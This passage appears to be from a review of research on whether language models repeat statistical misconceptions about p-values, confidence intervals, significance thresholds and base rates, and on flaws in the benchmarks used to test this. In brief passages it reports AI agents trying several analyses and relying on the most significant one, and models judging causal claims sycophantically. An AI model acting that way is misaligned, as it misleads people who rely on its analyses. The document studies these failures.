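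In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue that copying human language does not predict which errors will appear, or explain why they persist across models and why models make some that people do not. They borrow the idea of metacognitive myopia from psychology, where it describes people who use the information in front of them accurately but ignore where it came from. In their view, language models are excellent at finding patterns in text but lack any mechanism for checking whether that text is a fair sample.

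They list five symptoms of this:

- using invalid information
- giving weight to repeated information as if each copy were new
- neglecting base rates
- deciding by frequency
- drawing wrong conclusions from grouped data, for example by applying a pattern that holds for groups to individuals

They consider the first three well established and describe the last two as exploratory predictions.

The symptom of repeated information applies well to statistical errors. Suppose one lecturer's wrong definition is copied to 60 websites, while 40 statisticians each write their own correct one. A careful reader who knew this would treat the 60 copies as one source, but in prediction training each copy counts separately, so the wrong definition outnumbers the correct ones 60 to 40. Like inheritance, the theory traces errors to the training text, but it also offers a reason why they go uncorrected.

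The theory's claim that models cannot monitor themselves at all is harder to accept. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains signals that help predict whether its answers are accurate, and DeepSeek-R1's letter-by-letter count is a simple form of checking. The theory may describe a tendency that developers can reduce rather than a fixed limit.

Experiments on statistical questions suggest that inheritance is at most part of the story. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude made the same threshold errors as researchers, which is what inheritance predicts. But some of the models' interpretations were also highly erratic, and copying a common human error should produce a consistent mistake. The explanations can all be true at once, for different errors or even for the same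 one. They do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Inheritance | The model's errors, and their wording, match those common in its training text, and changing the text changes the errors |
| Failed reasoning | Errors become rarer when the model works step by step, and include some that people seldom make |
| Metacognitive myopia | Repeating a claim makes the model more likely to accept it, even if all the copies clearly come from one source |
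| Post-training pressure | The assistant makes the error more often than the pre-trained model from which developers built it |

### What would prove inheritance

The claim that a significant result is unlikely to be "due to chance" is much more common in textbooks than the claim that the null hypothesis is improbable. If models inherit their errors from textbooks, their output should show the same pattern. This would be easy to check, but a match would be only circumstantial evidence, because a model could arrive at a tempting misreading for the same reasons that people do.

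Tracing an answer to particular documents would be stronger evidence. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warned that a model may learn a false claim, such as that vaccines cause autism, as a pattern if it appears often enough. It added that no straightforward and affordable way existed at the time to link a model's output to specific training documents. Even a perfect match between an answer and a web page would show only that the model could have learned the error there, since thousands of other pages might have had the same effect.

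The decisive test would be to train several models on collections of text that differ only in the share of p-value definitions that are wrong, such as 0%, 20% and 60%. If models learn the error from the text, they should make it more often as that share rises, while their answers on unrelated subjects stay the same. Testing each model again after post-training would show how much of the error survives. Training large models several times is expensive, but small ones could show whether models learn the error this way.

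Kalai and colleagues cite several papers, including TruthfulQA, as showing that models repeat errors from their training data. For statistical errors, the studies discussed here each examined either text or models, not both. Cassidy and colleagues counted errors in books. McShane and colleagues attribute models' errors to the human-written text the models learned from, but their experiment varied the questions and the p-values, not the training text.

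## How often do models accept or repeat the errors?

In tests so far, language models reject most well-known false statements about p-values and confidence intervals when asked whether the statements are true. They are less reliable at explaining why, and an answer that corrects one error may introduce another. It is less clear how often models make these errors when the question doesn't hint at one. No published test of these misconceptions seems to cover models released since mid-2026, so the known rates describe older models.

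### Early tests of ChatGPT

The first studies used ChatGPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Ordak (2023), in *ChatGPT's Skills in Statistical Analysis Using the Example of Allergology*, asked it 40 questions about data from allergy patients, mostly about which test to use. It fully answered about half. Many of the wrong answers recommended a test without addressing whether the sample was too small for it. Ordak also asked one question three times. ChatGPT first recommended one test. The second time, it recommended another, then withdrew it because that test requires independent observations. The third time, it recommended the withdrawn test again. Choosing an unsuitable test differs from misreading a p-value, but these inconsistent answers show that asking each question only once gives weak evidence about a model.

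Other early tests did turn up misconceptions. In a 2024 Amstat News article, a statistician described asking ChatGPT how to tell which variables are important in a linear regression, a method that predicts one quantity from several others. ChatGPT replied that a variable with a p-value below a level such as 0.05 "can be considered important". This confuses statistical significance with importance, a mistake the question did not suggest.

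*Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (McGee and Sadler, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 would fail a 16-question exam for first-year graduate students, while its successor, GPT-4, would do well. An exam grade reflects both calculation and understanding, so researchers turned to statements that isolate particular errors.

### Judging false statements

In *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025) took their statements from Greenland and colleagues' list of misinterpretations, counting 26 instead of 25. They gave each statement to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. All three models are now old.

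The researchers used two prompts. One placed the statement in the context of null hypothesis significance testing, and the other only asked whether it was true or false. They judged both the verdict and the explanation in each answer. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 26.

| Model | Rejected, with context | Explanation fully correct, with context | Rejected, without context | Explanation fully correct, without context |
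|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 22 | 23 | 18 |

On average, the models rejected 97% of the statements with the context and 73% without it. Their explanations were fully correct in 85% of cases with the context and 54% without it. The figures without context are probably closer to ordinary use, because someone who holds a misconception is unlikely to know which context to supply.

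Rejecting 17 of 26 statements is a poor result, since someone tossing a coin for each statement would do at least that well about one time in 12. But the Llama models were not simply guessing, because a guesser could not have produced 10 or 14 fully correct explanations.

Weise and colleagues conclude that performance depended more on the prompt than on the model. That is true of the Llama models, which rejected eight or nine more statements when given the context, but GPT-4 rejected only two more. Naming the theory of significance testing in the prompt may lead a model to give the answer found in specialist texts, or it may simply hint that the statement is meant to mislead.

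Without the context, the models did best on statements about a single p-value, rejecting 82% of them. They rejected 67% of the statements that compared p-values or drew predictions from them, 60% of those about confidence intervals and 50% of those about power. The figure for power comes from only six judgements, with three models each judging two statements. Still, one would expect this order if the models' training text contained many corrections of the basic p-value fallacy and few corrections of the other errors.

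A 2026 preprint, *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, tested six set-ups of language models on 25 false statements through their ordinary chat pages. The researchers asked for verdicts and corrections in one prompt, and only for the labels "correct" or "incorrect" in the other. They submitted the statements all at once in some chats and one at a time in others, and repeated the prompts in separate chats to see whether the answers changed.

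The models rejected most of the statements. When they received all 25 together, their errors clustered on a few statements that they repeatedly got wrong, though which ones depended on the model and the prompt. They made far fewer errors when they received one statement at a time, and in some set-ups they made none. A model judging 25 statements in one reply may write less about each, which leaves less room to work out why a statement is false. The preprint does not test this explanation.

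### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

In *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, answers that correctly rejected a false statement often contained other fallacies in their explanations. The researchers identified these by comparing the explanations with a list of fallacies they had drawn up in advance.

A model can correct one misconception and introduce another in the same answer. In a hypothetical exchange, a user asks whether p = 0.03 in a drug trial means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. The model correctly says no and defines the p-value properly, but then adds that the drug therefore works because 0.03 is below 0.05. This treats a result below the threshold as proof, and the user would be more confident in the new misconception because the rest of the answer was sound.

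The preprint's most frequent fallacies included these:

- treating the other assumptions of the statistical model as secondary
- reading too much certainty into a confidence interval
- relying on thresholds as a ritual
- giving the hypothesis of no effect a special status
- dividing results into "significant" and "non-significant" without qualification
- mixing two incompatible theories of testing

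The two theories in the last item come from Ronald Fisher, who used the p-value as a graded measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who used a fixed threshold to choose between two actions. Many textbooks blend the two theories.

In *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?*, Rovetta and Mansournia (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 what a confidence interval is, and its answer included both a wrong reading and a correct one. The question was open, so there was no false statement to reject. ChatGPT gave the wrong reading first, saying that the confidence level is "the probability that the interval will contain the true population parameter". It then gave an example with the correct reading, that if we drew many samples and computed an interval from each, "about 95% of those intervals would contain the true population mean".

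The first sentence is ambiguous because it is true of the procedure but not of an already calculated interval. A beginner would hardly notice the difference, and the rest of the answer supported the wrong reading. ChatGPT went on to say that if an interval leaves out a value, "the population mean is unlikely to be that value". This is the inverse-probability fallacy, because it assigns a probability to the true mean based on the interval alone.

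Stricter graders count more explanations as wrong, and Rovetta and Mansournia are very strict. ChatGPT told them that a low p-value suggests that the observed results would be unlikely under the null hypothesis, and that this counts as evidence of a "significant effect". They called the whole passage "completely incorrect and misleading". The second part deserves criticism because it invites readers to confuse significance with importance. But the first part is close to the American Statistical Association's first principle, that a p-value can indicate how badly data fit a model. Rovetta and Mansournia also faulted both chatbots for knowing little about S-values, a recent alternative to p-values that few textbooks teach, though a model can lack this knowledge without holding any misconception.

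The same caution applies to the 2026 preprint. An explanation that says "the interval shows where the true effect lies" is wrong by any standard, but one that blends Fisher's approach with Neyman and Pearson's repeats what most students learn, and statisticians disagree about how much harm the blend does. Grading against a strict list of fallacies will turn up more errors than grading against a lenient one. Weise and colleagues also found a gap between verdicts and explanations when they judged explanations of much the same statements, which suggests that strictness is not the only cause. In their test with context, the three models gave 76 correct verdicts and 66 fully correct explanations. Without context, they gave 57 and 42.

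A model can also explain correctly why a causal claim fails and then label the claim valid. Chang (2026) describes such cases in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, for example when the model's written reasoning identified that sicker patients had received a different treatment. A score based on labels alone would count this as a misconception about cause and effect. It is therefore not safe to judge a model by only its labels or only its explanations.

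### Scores on a whole introductory course

A list of false statements covers only a narrow part of statistics. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 90 questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Forty of the questions were the CAOS inventory, a test for a first college statistics course on which American students average about 54%. The rest came from a high-school exam, an exam for doctoral students and a set of free-answer questions. Each model received one question at a time, without examples or any memory of earlier questions.

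Scores on CAOS, a 40-question test of introductory statistics, ranged from 47.5% for Google's Gemini 2.0 to 82.5% for Gemini 3.1, which still missed seven questions. Every model except Gemini 2.0 scored above the student average, and newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company.

Those wrong answers may not reflect misconceptions. Twenty of the 40 items require the reader to interpret an image, such as a histogram. The models received the images, but a model that misreads the height of a bar can answer incorrectly without having a misconception. Apart from Gemini 2.0, no model missed more than 15 items, so the image items could account for all of the other models' errors. McGee and colleagues report only totals, not results for individual items, so it is unclear whether they do.

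The scoring also counted unanswered questions as errors. Some models replied that they lacked the information to reach a conclusion, and others returned nothing because of a technical fault or a content filter. The table separates these cases for six of the models, using all 73 multiple-choice questions from the three exams. The last column shows the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered.

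| Model | CAOS score | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 49 | 7 | 17 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% | 56 | 13 | 4 | 81% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.5% | 57 | 16 | 0 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 54 | 18 | 1 | 75% |
| Claude 4.6 | 67.5% | 50 | 18 | 5 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.5% | 40 | 15 | 18 | 73% |

Grok 4.3, from xAI, had the highest total, but GPT-5 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. The last column favors models that skip hard questions, so it is not a fair ranking either, but it shows that Gemini 2.0's very low total is due in large part to missing answers. Declining to answer was sometimes right, because seven questions on the high-school exam depended on a result from an earlier question, which the models never saw. Grok 4.3 gave a definite answer to every multiple-choice question, including at least four of these seven.

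McGee and colleagues also analysed the explanations with a program that sorts texts into topics by the words they contain. The explanations from all 15 models covered much the same topics, such as hypothesis testing and randomization. The researchers conclude that the models differ less in which concepts they use than in how reliably they apply them. The researchers add that explanations often sound plausible but contain subtle errors. Their method cannot measure how often this happens, because correct and incorrect accounts of a confidence interval use nearly the same words. Scoring the free answers would be a better test, but they have left that to a later study.

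The models' total scores also do not show whether they, like most students who took CAOS, accept both a correct interpretation of a p-value and a wrong one. Comparing each model's answers to the three items on interpreting p-values would take almost no work, and it would test whether the model applies the definition or only recognizes it.

Broader tests of statistical skill reveal even less about misconceptions. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 404 questions on 18 topics and 30 modelling tasks adapted from professional competitions, and found that current models still fall short of reliable analysis. A model can fail such a task because it chooses the wrong method, misuses software or misinterprets the results, and only the last of these is likely to involve the kind of misreading that statistics educators study.

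### Interpreting a result

People often ask models to analyse data. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, Staudt (2026) tested seven models on data from a survey of 134 Swiss schoolchildren. Of the 65 children with knee pain, 59 rode a kick scooter (91%), compared with 55 of the 69 without knee pain (80%). The models had to choose a test, carry it out and interpret the result, and Staudt graded each step from A to G.

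The difference is not significant at the 0.05 level, and a careless reader will wrongly conclude from this that scooters have nothing to do with knee pain. The reference answer is that the data do not provide enough evidence of an association. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 received an A for interpretation, and both pointed out that very few of the children did not ride scooters. ChatGPT 5.4 received a B, which indicates minor errors.

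Two small models, Apertus 8B and Phi 4, also received an A for interpretation, although they had failed to work out how many children took part and had built their tables from wrong numbers. A model could therefore earn an A for putting a test result into acceptable words, even if the result was wrong. The study also used only one data set and one prompt, and Staudt did all the grading.

Staudt concludes that none of the models can replace statistical software, mainly because none reproduced the software's p-value of 0.12. The three leading models reported 0.07. The software had applied Yates' correction, which makes this kind of test more cautious in small tables, and the models had not. Omitting the correction is a choice of method, and Staudt calculates the test both ways. Leaving it out changes neither the conclusion nor the correct interpretation, so it is not evidence of a misconception.

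All of these tests tell the model, more or less openly, that statistical interpretation is the point of the question. Models may do worse when it is a side issue. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) includes a simple demonstration with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One source claimed a rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size cannot be so precise. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies from sample to sample, is

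√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

and the interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When the models saw this source alone, they worked out that the reported interval was far too narrow, and Sonnet called it "mathematically implausible". When it was one of several sources that they had to weigh up, the same models praised it as "methodologically rigorous" and "statistically robust". They could do the calculation, but did not do it when the task drew attention elsewhere.

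Models can also make statistical errors when they analyse data on their own. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested AI agents, programs in which a model writes and runs its own analysis, on data for which the right answer was "no effect". Some agents still answered with a strong "yes". The researchers attribute the vast majority of these answers to agents either misinterpreting statistical significance or trying several analyses and relying on the most significant one. In two of their examples, the agent seems to have taken high p-values as a sign of strong significance, which is the reverse of what they mean. People rarely make that mistake, so it looks more like failed reasoning than an error copied from web text.

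### What a score can hide

Every statement in Weise and colleagues' test and in the 2026 preprint is false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would score 100% without knowing any statistics. Chang found a similar tendency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which rejected nearly all the invalid claims in a test about associations but also 60% of the valid ones. On a list of 25 false and 25 true statements, a model that rejected all the false ones and 60% of the true ones would score 100% on the false half and 70% overall. Chang therefore reports both the share of valid claims each model accepts and the share of invalid claims it rejects.

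Models probably did not get all of their good results on statistical statements by rejecting everything. The smaller Llama model rejected all 26 statements when it had the context, which could mean it was rejecting indiscriminately, but it accepted nine without it. In the 2026 preprint, the models made more errors when they received all 25 statements together, even though that format made it easier to detect that every statement was false. Correct explanations are further evidence against indiscriminate rejection. Mixing in true statements would be a firmer check.

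Forcing models to answer "true" or "false" causes the opposite problem, because it can hide a tendency to hedge. Chang also tested claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" (it depends) in 92% of cases and rejected far fewer of the invalid claims than the older GPT-4 Turbo did. A forced choice would also penalize a model that sensibly objects to vague wording, such as "likely" in Hoekstra and colleagues' statement that a null hypothesis is "likely" to be incorrect.

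Another difficulty is that the test items are public. Greenland and colleagues' article, which prints a correction with each false statement, has been free to read since 2016, and CAOS dates from the 2000s. A model that saw the items in training may recall the verdict but still fail on a new example of the same error. This might partly explain why models' labels are better than their explanations, since a one-word verdict is easier to recall than an argument. The obvious remedy is to write new items that test the same misconceptions.

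New test questions can mislead too. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question that 87% of first-year students answered correctly and that GPT-5.2 got wrong 97% of the time. The cause was the word "comoving", introduced in translation, which the researchers replaced with "attached" before running the question again. If a misconception is defined as a systematic pattern of error, the 97% error rate would have looked like an unusually clear case. But a pattern of error is evidence of a misconception only if it persists when the question is reworded, so researchers need to test each idea with several differently worded questions.

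Educational researchers use a method called differential item functioning to identify questions that are much harder for one group than for another of similar overall ability. Its original purpose was to detect questions that are unfair to a demographic group. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies it to people and six chatbots, using a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. The same analysis of CAOS could separate questions that are hard for everyone from those that are hard only for models, perhaps because they include an image.

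Finally, the answer key may be wrong or too narrow. In *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, ChatGPT and Claude at first seemed to have made mistakes in 7.7% of the categories of results. All of these were quartiles, the values that divide data into quarters, and the models had used a different but equally valid definition. One reference answer in Staudt's paper describes the alternative hypothesis as a "statistically significant relationship" between two variables. This is wrong because significance is a property of a test result, and the hypothesis is only that a relationship exists, as the paper correctly says elsewhere. A grader who followed that reference answer literally would mark down a correct response.

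McGee and colleagues checked their answer keys by reviewing every question that at most one model had answered "correctly". They found two wrong keys, both in the high-school exam. One concerned the names of sampling methods and the other the kind of conclusion that a study allowed. This is an easy and effective way to catch a key that contradicts nearly all the models, but it cannot catch an error that the key and the models share. For example, the Greek survey of medical residents counted a misreading of a confidence interval as the best answer. Models with the same misconception would have been marked correct on that question, so this check would not have flagged it.

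## Do models treat 0.05 as a line between effect and no effect?

Models available in 2024 often treated 0.05 as a line between effect and no effect. McShane and colleagues described an invented trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, then asked which drug would give a new patient the better chance. All twelve models they tested mostly answered drug A when the p-value was 0.049, but nine of them mostly did not when it was 0.051.

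The recovery rates stay the same, so only a larger trial can lower the p-value, and the difference in size is small. About 297 patients per group would give p = 0.051, and about 302 would give p = 0.049. The 2019 editorial against the phrase "statistically significant", quoted in *Authors' Reply* (Stang and Rothman, 2024), used the same two p-values as its example of results that are not "categorically different".

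Much larger gaps between p-values can also mean little. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane points out that a study with p = 0.005 and a replication with p = 0.19 are entirely compatible. If the two studies are equally precise, a test of the difference between their results gives a p-value of about 0.29.

### The original experiments on researchers

The questions come from *Blinding Us to the Obvious* (2016), in which McShane and Gal put them to researchers in fields such as medicine, psychology and economics. Each researcher read a summary of an invented experiment with a p-value above or below 0.05. They were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, even when the question was only which group in the study had the higher average. Answering that question doesn't require a p-value. In a follow-up, *Statistical Significance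 and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), McShane and Gal found that statisticians made the same errors, though somewhat less often.

*Hypothesis Testing and Confidence Interval Misinterpretations among Psychology Researchers and Students* pools the answers of 118 psychologists on the editorial boards of three journals. Changing the p-value from 0.01 to 0.27 shifted their answers by 27 percentage points, even though the effect size was the same. Andrew Gelman argues in *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017) that the main misconception here is "the use of significance testing to finesse real uncertainty", rather than a technical one.

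### The test of twelve models

McShane and colleagues gave three of these questions to five versions of ChatGPT, three of Gemini and four of Claude in August and September 2024. The models had to describe a result in one question, make a prediction in another and give advice in the third. The researchers asked each question with ten different p-values, from 0.01 to about 0.27, including 0.049 and 0.051. They also included 0.099 and 0.101 because some researchers use 0.10 as their threshold.

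The researchers also varied the prompt. One version had only the question, another added the six principles of the American Statistical Association (ASA), and a third added only the principle that warns against relying on thresholds. They ran every combination 100 times, which produced about 144,000 answers.

### Describing a result

The description question is about terminal cancer patients. Group A wrote daily about their blessings and lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, while group B wrote about other people's misfortunes and lived an average of 7.5 months. The model had to choose the most accurate summary: group A lived longer, group A lived for less time, the groups were no different, or it cannot be determined.

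Group A lived longer on average, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. A p-value can affect what we infer about other patients, but it cannot change the averages for these patients. To make this clear, every answer option in half of the trials began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". The table shows how often the models still answered "no different".

| Model | "No different", with the opening phrase (of 3,000) | "No different", without it (of 3,000) |
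|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 776 | 1,566 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none reported | 770 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11 | 588 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 | 242 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 336 | 180 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 160 | 141 |
| GPT-4o | none reported | 110 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63 | 78 |

The other four models each gave this answer at most once. The answer wrongly treats a non-significant result as proof of no difference, even though the question states the difference.

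Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers depended heavily on the opening phrase. With the phrase, it was right every time at the five p-values in the main results. With neither the phrase nor the ASA principles in the prompt, it was right 100 times out of 100 at p = 0.049 and never at p = 0.051. It never answered "no different", so its wrong answers must have been "cannot be determined". Perhaps the model read the shorter wording as asking whether writing about blessings prolongs life in general. "Cannot be determined" would then be a reasonable answer, but it would be equally reasonable at 0.049. McShane and colleagues were surprised that the opening phrase helped the models, because it had made little difference to human researchers.

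Some errors were unrelated to a threshold. In 258 of 6,000 trials, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that group A lived for less time. With the opening phrase, Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at a higher p-value, answering correctly 59 times out of 100 at p = 0.099 and all 100 times at p = 0.101.

The main results also overstate how well a few models did, because they cover only five of the ten p-values. Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect score at those five without the opening phrase, so its 141 answers of "no different" must all have come at the other five, presumably the highest ones.

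### Predicting which drug works better

The prediction question, about drugs A and B, is harder because it concerns patients outside the trial. McShane and colleagues count "more likely to recover with drug A" as correct at every p-value. They assume a flat prior, which treats every possible difference between the drugs, in either direction, as equally plausible before the trial.

With a flat prior, the plausible values of the true difference after the trial form a bell curve around the observed difference of 8 percentage points. The part of the curve below zero is the probability that drug B is better. It equals half the p-value, because the p-value counts extreme results in both directions and this part of the curve covers only one. So:

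P(drug A is better) = 1 − p/2

This formula gives a probability of 0.9755 that one drug is better than the other at p = 0.049, and 0.9745 at p = 0.051. Even at p = 0.26, the probability is 0.87. Using the formula is not an example of the inverse-probability fallacy, because its prior is explicit. The result is also different from the probability of the null hypothesis.

The next table shows how often each model favoured drug A, out of 100 trials without the ASA principles. It includes the advice question, which asks which drug physicians should prescribe. The researchers later added o3-mini, a January 2025 model that works through a problem before answering, and its results are in the last row.

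| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Prediction, p = 0.101 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 63 | 2 |
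| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75 | 23 | 7 | 71 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 93 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 0 |

When the models did not predict that drug A was better, nearly all of them answered "cannot be determined". Whether this is an error depends on the prior probability that the drug works. *Redefine Statistical Significance XX*, a post on a statistics blog, describes p-values just below 0.05 as at best weak evidence against the null hypothesis. Colquhoun calculates that if only one drug in ten works, a result at p = 0.05 has a 76% chance of being a false positive. Someone who starts with that much doubt about the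 drug can reasonably answer "cannot be determined".

But they should say so at 0.049 as well, because the two p-values are almost equally weak evidence. "Cannot be determined" is therefore a defensible answer, but switching to it when the p-value rises by 0.002 is a mistake. Drug A also remains the better choice for a patient who had no reason to favour drug B beforehand, even if the drugs may well be equally good.

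Some philosophers and statisticians defend thresholds. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that a claim has been tested only if some results would not count as evidence for it. A researcher who chose 0.05 in advance could then announce a finding at 0.049 but not at 0.051. But this is a rule for when to announce a finding, and the question was which drug was more likely to help, with no threshold set.

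### Advising a doctor

At p = 0.051, the twelve models favoured drug A in 58% of trials on the advice question, compared with 29% on the prediction question. Human researchers also did better when they had to make a decision. Part of the models' improvement may come from the answer options, which included drug A, drug B and "no difference" but not "cannot be determined".

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus mostly recommended drug A when the p-value was 0.049, but answered "no difference" every time when it was 0.051. "No difference" is harder to defend than "cannot be determined", because it means telling doctors that the drugs are equally good when the only trial favours one of them. However, the models could not decline to choose, even if they otherwise would have.

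McShane and Gal's 2017 paper included a similar question, and a commenter on Gelman's blog objected that nobody can choose a drug sensibly without knowing its price and side effects. Another replied that the question was only about how to maximize the chance of recovery, and the first agreed. The objection is stronger for the version given to models, which leaves out the phrase about maximizing recovery. But price and side effects are the same at p = 0.049 and p = 0.051, so they wouldn't explain why a model answered differently at those two values.

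### Adding the ASA principles to the prompt

McShane and colleagues expected the ASA principles to help, but found that they did not and arguably made matters worse. The clearest evidence comes from the description question, which has an undisputed right answer. Without the opening phrase, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 100 times out of 100 at p = 0.051. With all six principles it was right 11 times, and with only the warning about thresholds it was never right.

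On the prediction question, the average results for the twelve models were as follows.

| Added to the prompt | Favoured drug A at p = 0.049 | Favoured drug A at p = 0.051 | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 29% | 69 |
| All six principles | 87% | 5% | 82 |
| Only the warning about thresholds | 73% | 13% | 60 |

Adding either the single warning or the six principles to the prompt made the models favour drug A less often on both sides of the 0.05 threshold. The six principles also widened the gap between how often the models favoured it on each side. The single warning narrowed that gap slightly, but mainly because some models no longer favoured drug A even at 0.049. Claude 3 Haiku had always favoured drug A at the p-values in the main results, but it never did so at 0.051 when the prompt included the six principles.

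McShane and colleagues suggest that the models give p-values and significance more weight because the principles mention them so often. The warning against basing conclusions "only" on whether a p-value passes a threshold may itself draw attention to the threshold. They did not test either idea.

Another possibility is that the principles made some models more cautious. With only the warning in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped favouring drug A, even at p = 0.01. McShane and colleagues call this inexplicable and count every answer as wrong. But the model may have applied the warning strictly and declined to draw a conclusion from one trial's p-value. It did stop treating 0.049 and 0.051 differently. Caution cannot explain the errors on the description question, though, because answering that question involves no uncertainty.

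The later run of o3-mini was a partial exception. On the description question with the opening phrase, it was right 15 times out of 100 at p = 0.101, compared with 61 when the six principles were added and 72 when only the warning was added. On the prediction question at p = 0.051, the warning raised its score from 0 to 37. But neither the principles nor the warning changed its advice much.

### The effect of one-letter answers

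The prompts told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, so that a program could count the answers. Under that instruction, a model that does not reason before it replies cannot work through the question or add a qualification such as "probably drug A, but the evidence is weak". An open conversation can leave a better impression. *Redefine Statistical Significance XX* sums up one about p-values with "ChatGPT rocks".

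The format probably isn't the whole explanation, because o3-mini reasons before it answers and still switched at 0.05. When McShane and colleagues asked the models to explain some of their choices, the explanations tended to rely on the threshold. At p = 0.051, GPT-4o wrote that there was "not enough statistical evidence to reject the null hypothesis". That is correct for a test at the 0.05 level, but the trial may still provide evidence about which drug is better. When the researchers left out the p-value, GPT-4o objected that the study "doesn't tell us if this difference is statistically significant".

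Running the same prompt a hundred times shows how strongly a model leans towards an answer to that wording, but not whether it would answer other wordings the same way. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for ChatGPT and Gemini and to 0.5 for Claude, because Claude's temperature range is half as wide. But if the setting works in the usual way, a temperature of 0.5 turns an 80% preference into 94%, so Claude's switches between answers may look sharper than the other models'.

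The correct answer was also Option A every time. A model that ignored the p-value, or always picked the first option, would have scored 100%. Claude 3 Haiku did not always pick the first option, since its answers changed when the researchers added the ASA principles. But its high score on the original prediction question does not show that it understood why the threshold is unimportant. Swapping the drugs' results in half of the trials would show whether a model prefers Option A or the better drug.

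### Newer and larger models

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five ChatGPT versions tested, did worst of them on the description question. But Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, did best of the Claude models, and o3-mini did worse on the description question than every other ChatGPT version except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

McShane speculated to Kellogg Insight that newer and bigger models may be better at imitating people, including their mistakes. The TruthfulQA team explained its early results the same way, but later models did better on that test. McShane and colleagues doubt that more data, larger models or human feedback will solve the problem, and suggest that it may take a radically different kind of AI. That is a broad forecast, and their evidence for it comes from models that developers have since replaced several times.

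No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence on whether reasoning helps comes from a broader test of research integrity, *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026). It compared nine pairs of models on the same prompts, with reasoning switched on for one model in each pair and off for the other. Reasoning significantly improved one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash 9B, and made another, GPT 5.4 Mini, significantly worse. The other seven differences were not significant, which does not mean that reasoning had no effect on those models.

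In a small sign of progress, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did not take a non-significant result as proof of no association in Staudt's test of data analysis. But Staudt did not check whether they would interpret the same data differently at p = 0.049. McShane and Gal's questions would test this directly, and McShane and colleagues print them in full, so the experiment would be easy to repeat on current models.

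## Do models take base rates and comparison groups into account?

Some misconceptions come from leaving out a number. Someone who hears about a positive test may not ask how common the disease is (the base rate), and someone who hears that 60 people recovered on a remedy may not ask how many recovered without it. Models usually handle the base rate well when a question states it in a familiar form. They have done worse when they had to supply it themselves, and models from 2024 did badly at comparing people who took a remedy with people who did not.

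### A screening test in counts

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test detects 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). If 1,000 people take the test, the results are:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Do not have it | 99 | 891 | 990 |
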